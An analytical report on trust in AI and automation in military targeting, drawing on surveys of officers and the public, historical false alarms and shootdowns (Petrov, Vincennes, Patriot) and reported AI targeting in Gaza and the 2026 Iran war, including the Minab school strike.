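Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but the size of each effect depends on the range the researcher chose, so the result does not show that officers care about civilian deaths three times as much as about precision. One officer described the worst case as "1k–2k civilian casualties", whereas precision only varied from moderate to maximum. Varying precision from 10 to 99 per cent might have produced a much bigger effect.

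Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but his averages suggest a milder view. On his trust scale, where 0.5 is the midpoint, even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. Of the averages he reports in the text, only the one for the highest civilian toll, at 0.47, falls below the midpoint.

Before officers rated the system, the survey also told them how precise it was and how many people it killed, which nobody tells a targeting cell. Their answers show that they would, sensibly, trust a better system more if they knew it was better. They don't show whether officers would notice that a system was worse than its supplier claimed. The West Point cadets likewise relied on a description that didn't indicate how accurate their adviser was.

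An accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. One officer wrote that for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" they would want accuracy above 95 per cent. In the earlier invented example of a territory with 30,000 combatants among a million adults, a system that finds 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of civilians would classify about 95.3 per cent of all adults correctly. It would meet this officer's threshold, but only 38 per cent of the people it flagged would be combatants.

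The sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings from a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. It presents the results as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield, while the journal article presents them as evidence about strategic decisions in the war room. The scenario fits the battlefield better because it describes a technology that troops use rather than advice to a commander, so the results are fairly weak evidence of how a general would treat a recommended course of action. Officers' views may also have changed since 2023, when most of them had not yet seen tools like Maven at work. Lushenko found that trainee officers in American universities were more willing than these senior officers to accept less accurate systems, particularly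 when the systems contributed most to the mission.

Evidence from other armed forces is scarcer than it appears from the literature. Lushenko cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) as showing that senior British officers weigh similar factors when they judge AI. But that study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to extend a person's body or mind beyond its normal capabilities. Its data come from nine focus groups and a survey that asked 43 serving personnel how important and appropriate they found nine ethical principles, including informed consent and privacy, so it offers little support for claims about trust in targeting software. In Finland, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 about whether AI in warfare is ethically acceptable, but an officer can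 think a system is acceptable and still doubt that it works.

### What pollsters asked the public

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest survey of the public. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". One item, "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes", is very close to the subject of this report.

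The least popular use in all nine countries was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average score was still above the midpoint of 4 everywhere except Britain, where it was 3.89. Picking targets for air strikes was more acceptable, so its average was on the approving side in at least eight countries. The sample leaves out Israel, Ukraine and Russia, where people have more direct experience of such systems.

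Three American polls asked more directly about human control. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) followed less than two weeks later. YouGov asked whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions.

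| Poll | Sample | Statement or question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 adults, nine countries | AI identifies potential targets for air strikes | More appropriate than not in at least eight countries |
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults | A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% agree |
| ITIF | Same | AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% agree |
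| ITIF | Same | Whom do you trust most on AI decisions? | Independent review board 22%; military 14%; AI companies 14%; not sure 25% |
| ARI | 2,200 US adults | Lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree; 11% disagree |
| YouGov | US adults | Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 11% do; 73% do not |

Americans appear to trust the presence of a human more than the software or the military. Although 14 per cent named the military, respondents could name only one institution, and many of the others may trust it too. Opinions on these questions are also not firmly held. In the ITIF poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. ARI also asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, and 29 per cent agreed. At least 93 people must therefore have agreed both with that and with the statement that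 lethal force should involve human judgment. They may have had rare exceptions in mind, or they may not have read the questions closely.

The American polls compare a human decision with a machine acting alone, and do not cover decision-support systems. They therefore cannot show whether people who want a human to make the final decision would accept an officer who clicks "approve" after twenty seconds, or only one who studies the file for an hour. A pollster could test this by telling half the sample that an officer approves every strike, and the other half that the officer takes twenty seconds to review each one. The difference in support would show how much of it depends on assuming that the officer checks carefully.

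People's views on military AI also seem to depend more on their general opinion of AI than on what they know about targeting. Jungherr and colleagues found that support for the six military uses rose by 0.45 points for each extra point respondents gave AI's benefits to society. Support rose by 0.17 points for each extra point on hawkish views of foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference, except for the fully autonomous weapon. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries. If general opinion drives support, a good experience with a chatbot at work could make a voter more relaxed about Maven, even though that experience is no evidence of how well Maven recognises a launcher in snow.

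Americans' general opinion of AI is currently poor. YouGov (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans expect AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, while 16 per cent expect them to be positive. It also found that more people support than oppose limits on the military's use of AI tools. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports low trust in AI and concern about its use by the military.

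### What officials say

There is much less evidence about policymakers. Ministers, legislators and senior civil servants rarely answer surveys of this kind, so the closest substitute is the officers Lushenko surveyed, some of whom will eventually advise them. The other evidence is mainly public statements. Lushenko quotes an essay in which Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, imagined soldiers sipping coffee in their offices while an AI system manages robotic weapons. The passage expresses confidence in the technology's future, but it is weak evidence of how far either man would rely on a particular output. People who speak publicly about defence also often want to impress an enemy, a legislature or a supplier.

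The statement officials repeat most often is that humans always make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the US command responsible for the Middle East, said so in March 2026. Officials who say this are denying that software launches strikes on its own, and implying that an identifiable person is responsible for each one.

The assurance that officers approve each strike would be true whether they stopped every wrong target nomination or none. The public would learn more from the share of wrong nominations that officers stop.

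British officials use broader wording. In a 2024 passage that Lushenko quotes, the Ministry of Defence wrote that meaningful human control "must always be considered across a system's full lifecycle". This covers the stages before an officer sees a nomination, such as choosing training data and testing the model. However, considering human control is a weaker requirement than exercising it, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that a ministry had not considered it.

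### How trust at one level could support trust at another

*Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, starts from the premise that operators, commanders, political leaders and the public all have to trust AI before armed forces can use it effectively in decision-making. It also warns that more human oversight will not by itself prevent misuse. If each group bases its trust on what the others appear to believe, they could all end up trusting a system that nobody has tested properly.

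This could happen in stages, although no study has followed the whole sequence. A defence ministry announces that a system is precise. Voters, who cannot test the claim, find the system more acceptable, and legislators then feel less pressure to demand test results. The command uses the time the software saves to approve more targets instead of checking them better. The officer at the screen sees that everyone above has accepted the system and checks its outputs less carefully.

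Lushenko reports that, in survey experiments by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, Americans' approval of fully autonomous weapons fell most when the weapons were prone to error, especially to misidentifying targets. Claims of precision should therefore raise approval, at least of those weapons. Among the officers in Lushenko's study, international regulation raised trust nearly as much as maximum precision did, even though regulated and unregulated systems had the same precision and death tolls on average. Officers have good legal reasons to prefer regulated systems, but any who take regulation as a sign that someone else has tested the software may test it less themselves.

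There is no comparable evidence that public acceptance leads to fewer checks. In polls, most Americans say they do not trust AI with ethical decisions and call it too unreliable to act without oversight, which ought to put pressure on officials. But that pressure is mostly for a human to have the final say. A military can meet that demand by requiring an officer to approve every strike, however little the officer checks first, so public distrust could lead to more approvals without better checking.

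Stronger warnings about AI might not reduce public support for its military use. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that some respondents think their own country cannot go without such a dangerous technology, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot confirm that explanation.

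## Accident investigations from 1983 to 2003

Investigations of real incidents cover what crews did when they believed missiles or aircraft were heading for them. Surveys record only what people say they would trust, and nobody in the experiments was under attack. Three much-cited cases predate machine learning: a Soviet false alarm in 1983, the American shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the shootdowns of two allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003. The equipment was wrong in the Soviet and Patriot cases. On the American ship, the main computer had the right data, but the crew told their captain something else.

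### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites, and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether the United States had fired a nuclear missile. The system soon reported a second launch, and eventually five in all. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean passenger plane that month, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion.

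Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet satellite on watch viewed the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds could reflect sunlight as bright as a missile's exhaust. The three researchers call this explanation a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did a year later, when it began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

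If the system mistook sunlit clouds for launches, it reported more launches as more clouds caught the sun. The later reports repeated the same sensor's mistake, although they looked like confirmation of the first.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He expected the United States to start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only that year, and he considered the ground radar, which showed nothing, more reliable. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch.

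The empty radar screens were weaker evidence than they seem. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning and satellites perhaps 30, so radar would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The small number of missiles was better evidence because it counted against an attack immediately. Neither was conclusive. "I was only 50/50," Petrov told the Associated Press in an interview that the Los Angeles Times published as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

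In the interview, Petrov said he told his commander that the system was giving false information. The General Staff may already have known about the alarm, since Petrov recalled them asking him for details. In the popular version, however, he kept the alarm to himself and so prevented a nuclear war. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate.

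The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's research website, disputes the claim about retaliation too. At least three command centres stood between Petrov's unit and a decision, and the procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. After a warning, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, also played down the danger, though he said leaders would have waited for radar confirmation, not explosions.

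Soviet planners could wait because they designed their forces to retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites a document in which they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

These arguments make it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a war, but they don't show that the alarm was harmless. Podvig writes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high, and such a command in that tense autumn would have removed one of the barriers to a launch. He also writes that almost no documentary evidence exists on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. These sources can establish what the procedure was, but not how leaders would have followed it when they were frightened.

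### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried AEGIS, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. In a common account of the case, AEGIS was right and the crew rejected its output. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew seemed not to recognise this.

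The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of a Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only half of that account. AEGIS recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian because it could not identify aircraft types, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted when he endorsed the report. The computer held the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and a Mode III code from its transponder, a radio that answers identification queries. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy".

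The crew came to believe that the airliner was an F-14 fighter because they matched it with a transponder reply from the airfield it had left. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The device for querying transponders listened for replies from one area, which did not move with the selected aircraft. The supervisor left that area set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military plane on the ground there probably answered with a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual weather carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced an F-14 over the internal voice circuit. AEGIS never recorded a Mode II code from the airliner.

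The equipment's design therefore contributed to the mistake, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the listening area follow the selected aircraft.

The computer's data and the crew's accounts differed most on altitude. The right-hand column below shows what different crew members later said they had seen or heard.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude AEGIS recorded | What crew members recalled |
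|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | A report that the aircraft had dropped 5,000–6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The ship's tapes and testimony from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, both show that the airliner climbed throughout. At least one of the recollections seems to describe the airliner after the strike. Fogarty found that 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the water.

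Before he fired, the captain, Will Rogers, heard reports that the aircraft was descending, which investigators struggled to explain. Most came from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates and was shouting by the end. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or read out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could easily have pictured an aircraft dropping from 11,000 to 9,000 feet.

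*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short account by the director of the Navy's history office, offers another explanation. AEGIS first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used by the Sides. It gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. One detail in Fogarty's timeline fits this explanation: about two minutes before the launch, an operator called up track 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared a number at the same time, but his released conclusions do not mention a reused number.

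If Cox is right, the software helped mislead the crew by reusing a number within minutes, and the claim that "the system was right" needs further qualification. Practice under stress might help with scenario fulfilment, but it would not solve this problem, because an operator who calmly asks about the wrong number will still get the wrong answer.

### The check that took a glance

Someone could have caught the false reports, whatever their cause. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude in real time. Smaller console displays showed it as a number, so seeing a climb required comparing successive readings. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, noted that Rogers's air-warfare adviser had one of these displays in front of him. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. He explained that they came from people he had worked with and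 knew to be reliable: "I had no reason to doubt them."

The adviser over-trusted colleagues, not a machine. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The case is therefore poor evidence for automation bias. It is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody seems to have looked at the correct altitude and rejected it.

One officer challenged the identification. He saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it was a "possible" commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen. Nobody asked for two altitude readings a few seconds apart, which would have tested the report that the aircraft was diving.

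The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. But both signs fit an airliner almost as well as a fighter. The Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the airliner's route, so a normal flight would also have headed towards the ship. The pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

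The ship detected the airliner about seven minutes before the missiles hit it. Rogers learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had already held off once, when his adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, because the aircraft was not emitting any radar signals.

The danger of waiting longer depended on what the supposed F-14 was carrying. To drop bombs, it would have had to come within two miles, which would have taken about 75 more seconds from the ten-mile mark at the airliner's speed of 383 knots. With Maverick missiles, it could have fired from 13 miles, so it was already close enough. According to Cox, the Americans had no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with such missiles, but thought it possible. Rogers also needed enough distance for his own missiles to work.

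Over-trust in AEGIS did play a part on the other ship, the Sides. Cox writes that Commander David Carlson correctly judged the contact to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its AEGIS radar gave it a better picture than his own ship's simpler equipment. Fogarty's timeline records only that Carlson considered the aircraft no threat. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and one observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

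The Navy's inquiry into its own ship should also be read with some caution. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would discredit AEGIS. According to Cox, the released report left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the speedboats. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported that Carlson criticised the ship's aggressiveness in a naval magazine, writing that restraint "was not her long suit". These accounts do not undermine the altitude data, which the Sides corroborated. They do suggest that some causes arose before the last seven minutes, because a ship that had stayed at its assigned station would have had more time and attention for an approaching aircraft.

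### Patriot crews and the habit of approval

The Patriot shootdowns are much stronger evidence of over-trust. On 23 March 2003 an American battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so it appeared to be attacking the battery. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot.

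In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats and an operator decides whether to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. The Army preferred automatic mode for its speed, and stressed in its 2002 guidance how little time an operator has against a ballistic missile. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified target.

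British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's friend-or-foe query, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery also lacked the equipment to communicate directly with its headquarters, which would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay of seconds might have prevented the shootdown, even if nobody had thought of a good question to ask.

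In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a chance combination of human and technical failures. It found that the Army had not adapted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software to the mission.

Training added to the problem. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, argued that the crews had learned drills instead of judgment. In a phrase that Kahn and colleagues quote, they showed "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Kahn and colleagues also point to Patriot's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, crews had that reputation to rely on, orders that favoured speed and little practice in spotting false classifications.

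It is harder to say how much of this was bias in the individual operator. If a trusted system shows a missile heading for the crew and they have a minute to respond, approving the shot may be sensible given what they know. In that case, the fault lies mostly with the people who chose the classification rules, the default mode and the training. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that units defer because of their orders. But the Patriot crews both had such orders and trusted the system, so their case can't be used to separate the two causes.

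Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's guidance on Patriot with a Navy manual. That manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show whether the Navy had taught the ship's crew to be sceptical of AEGIS. It may even reflect lessons from the shootdown.

### Why Petrov could wait

| | Soviet alarm, 1983 | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
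| **Independent evidence** | Ground radar, but only after about 15 minutes | USS Sides, which did not share its view | Little, with no direct link to headquarters |
| **Time to decide** | Minutes | Under four minutes for the captain | About one minute |
| **Preparation** | Petrov expected a real attack to be massive | Well trained, but new to combat | Drills that stressed fast reactions |
| **Cost of waiting** | Low, because the Soviet Union planned to retaliate later | Possible loss of the ship | Possible loss of the battery |

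Checking an alarm against evidence that did not come from its source would have been a more useful habit than trusting the machine less. Less trust would have helped the Patriot crews, but the captain of the Vincennes needed someone to read the machine's altitude display. Petrov checked his alarm against radar and against his idea of what a real attack would look like. The Vincennes's air-warfare adviser could have checked his own console in a second or two, so lack of time does not explain every missed check.

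Petrov could wait more easily than the crews in the Gulf and Iraq because he was far from the supposed targets, other people would make the final decision, and their plans allowed for a delay. The crews believed that they might die if they waited. The same difference applies to targets nominated by AI. A staff that wants to strike a fixed building can usually postpone the attack at little risk to itself, but a crew under apparent missile attack may not be able to. The Patriot case is therefore more relevant to air defence than to most deliberate targeting.

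Training could make crews more likely to check even when waiting is dangerous. Fogarty recommended missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones fly like airliners and send civilian codes. Such exercises would give crews practice in recognising a false threat, which they don't get when every target is hostile. The Navy later developed decision training in response to the shootdown.

### The alarms and decisions that nobody counted

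Accident files are a biased sample. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project notes that Soviet false alarms "happened all the time", but most left only brief mentions, if any. Petrov said he would otherwise have forgotten his incident "like a bad dream", but the public knows about it because his former commander, a general, revealed it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Petrov's success is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. No Soviet officer ever faced a real American missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would always have been right. Petrov's account suggests that he did weigh the evidence, but dismissing the alarm without doing so would have led to the same outcome.

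Crews in the Gulf could also make the opposite mistake and wait too long to fire. An Iraqi jet struck the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and the United States then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Someone who studied only the Stark would recommend firing sooner, which is the opposite of what they would recommend after studying only the Vincennes.

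Counting only accidents can make the safer choice look more dangerous. Suppose crews follow their equipment 900 times and make nine fatal mistakes, and overrule it 100 times and make three. Investigators would blame reliance on the equipment for nine of the 12 accidents, even though crews made fatal mistakes 1 per cent of the time when they followed it and 3 per cent of the time when they overruled it.

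Few real figures of this kind exist. Fogarty's inquiry counted 150 warnings that American ships in the region issued to aircraft and other contacts in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic centre in the area in a single week. Crews had rarely needed to warn an airliner, which may be why they expected a fighter. The count does not include cases where an operator misidentified an aircraft and a colleague corrected the mistake before anyone fired.

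## Reports from Gaza and the 2026 war with Iran

Navy investigators could compare the Vincennes's tapes with what its crew remembered. Outsiders have no such records for AI targeting in Gaza and Iran, and depend mostly on journalists who quote unnamed officers and officials. Some of these sources describe approvals so quick they were almost automatic, a pattern that few of the experiments found. How much these accounts show about over-trust depends on what other evidence supports them and whether the fault lay with the operators or their orders.

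### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli military chose people to bomb in Gaza. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and been directly involved with AI that generated targets, according to Progressive Hub's reprint of the article, *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*.

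In this and an earlier investigation, +972 described three systems. Human Rights Watch explains in *Gaza* that the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people on their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the people Lavender has marked. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it alerts the military when those people return home, often to their families.

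Each system can fail in a different way. The Gospel could list a building that the enemy has left, Lavender could give a civilian a high score, and "Where's Daddy?" could place a man at home when he is out. Human Rights Watch (2024) asks whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for a targeted strike, and a phone can be in a house without its owner. The errors also compound. If Lavender were right about nine people in ten, and the location alert were right nine times in ten (an invented figure), both would be right only 81 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors.

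According to the officers' accounts, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list of potential targets reportedly held as many as 37,000 people. The dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers. If the developers labelled those workers as militants, the system would have learned to give other rescuers high scores too. +972 does not name its sources, and Fortune says it could not verify their claims.

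Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. If this means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. But "accuracy" can also mean the share of the whole population that a system classifies correctly. If that was the meaning, most of the names could have been wrong, as in the earlier example of an invented territory with a million adults.

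Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reports that one officer normally spent about 20 seconds checking each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officer also said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

Checking a target's sex stops a wrong nomination only when the person is a woman. Suppose 3,700 names on the list were wrong and one in twenty of those belonged to women. Officers who checked every name would stop 185 wrong nominations and let 3,515 through.

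A large army could probably have found the staff for longer reviews if its commanders had wanted them, even though officers would also have to check again before each strike. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names once at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which a team of 20 could finish in eight 40-hour weeks.

### What the Israeli military denies

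The Israeli military replied that some of the claims were baseless and others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. In a statement quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It said its analysts have various tools, including some that help them gather and analyse intelligence. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it also rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

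An interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database includes two further statements from the military. In one, the military said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. In the other, made before the Lavender story appeared, it acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

These statements conflict with +972's account less than they first seem to. An army could use software to score people, require an analyst to make the formal identification, and truthfully say that no AI system identifies operatives. A rule requiring independent examination also does not establish how long analysts spend on it. The accounts directly conflict on whether officers carried out that examination. The military could help settle this by publishing its review logs, which would show how long each file stayed open and how many names officers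 rejected.

### Where the fault would lie in Gaza

Readers often take the 20 seconds as proof of automation bias, but the same 20 seconds could result from an order.

| Account of what happened | Where the fault would lie | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers believed Lavender and stopped looking for errors | In the officers' judgment, and in the training and screens that shaped it | Training, displays and information about errors |
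| Commanders knew the error rate and required only a brief check | With the commanders who accepted it | The orders |
| Analysts examined every target independently, as the military's rules require | In the intelligence, or with any analyst who broke the rules | Enforcement of the rules, case by case |

Much of what +972's sources said suggests that commanders were responsible for the quick approvals. Longreads reports that early in the war the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. According to Fortune, officers also said the list was very long and most people on it were of low importance. If officers knew the error rate and approved names quickly because their commanders accepted it, they were not over-trusting the software, although their decisions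 may still have been unlawful.

Other details suggest that officers did defer to the software. The sources said they essentially treated its output as if it were a human decision. Common Dreams quotes one of them, whom +972 calls B., as saying that "at first, we did checks", which implies that the checks weakened later. People who stop finding errors may stop looking for them, but impatient commanders could cause the same decline.

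Officers who took part in the strikes may find it easier to blame a machine or an order than their own judgment, and the military has legal and political reasons to deny that it had such a policy. Having six sources makes the officers' account somewhat more credible, because six people are less likely than one to be motivated by a private grievance. But readers cannot tell whether the six served in different units or worked in the same room during the same few weeks.

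A better identification system would also not have prevented all of the civilian deaths. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, led to entire families dying in their homes. Even if Lavender correctly identifies a fighter and "Where's Daddy?" correctly places him at home, an officer can still approve a bomb that kills his children. The command decides how many civilians may die with him.

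The legal scholars Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany go further and argue that such systems could increase destruction even when every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find and strike every fighter. Faster target production removes that limit. Shereshevsky calls this argument theoretical and leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would have been much less destructive without the software.

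### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The best account of how American staff chose their targets is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are officials who took part in an internal Pentagon inquiry. They asked for anonymity and said they could share only some of what they knew.

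According to these officials, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, which they now use after intelligence comes in and before the later reviews.

The Decoder, relying on earlier press reports, writes that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is so close to the number of targets struck that outlets may have confused the two as they repeated one another's reports. If both figures are right, staff either rejected almost none of Claude's suggestions or rejected many and found other targets elsewhere. A count of rejected suggestions would settle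 this, but none is public.

"Suggested" could also mean several things. Claude might have found new sites in recent intelligence, retrieved known ones from a database, or ranked a list that people had already compiled. Bloomberg's description of the work that Maven sped up sounds more like sorting and ranking, although Bloomberg does not say which part of Maven did it. The difference matters because an officer can check a newly found site by looking at the evidence that led to it, but when software ranks an old list, the evidence for each entry may predate the software's use by years.

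A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Staff drew up the target list beforehand, so this rate does not show how long they had to review each target. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 50 people could do in three hours and 20 minutes. Checking a target properly takes far longer than ten minutes, so this is a lower limit, but it suggests that the pace of the strikes did not itself prevent a short second look.

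The officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. In remarks to Bloomberg that appear in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as firing back at an attacker, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The planners of the Iran campaign were working to a deadline that their own government had set, unlike the Patriot crews, who had about a minute because a missile seemed to be coming at them.

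### The strike on the school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The site had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and the two had separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Associated Press, quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, found that the school had its own website and that online maps labelled it as a school.

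The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. CNN's sources said the military's own damage assessment confirmed American responsibility. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

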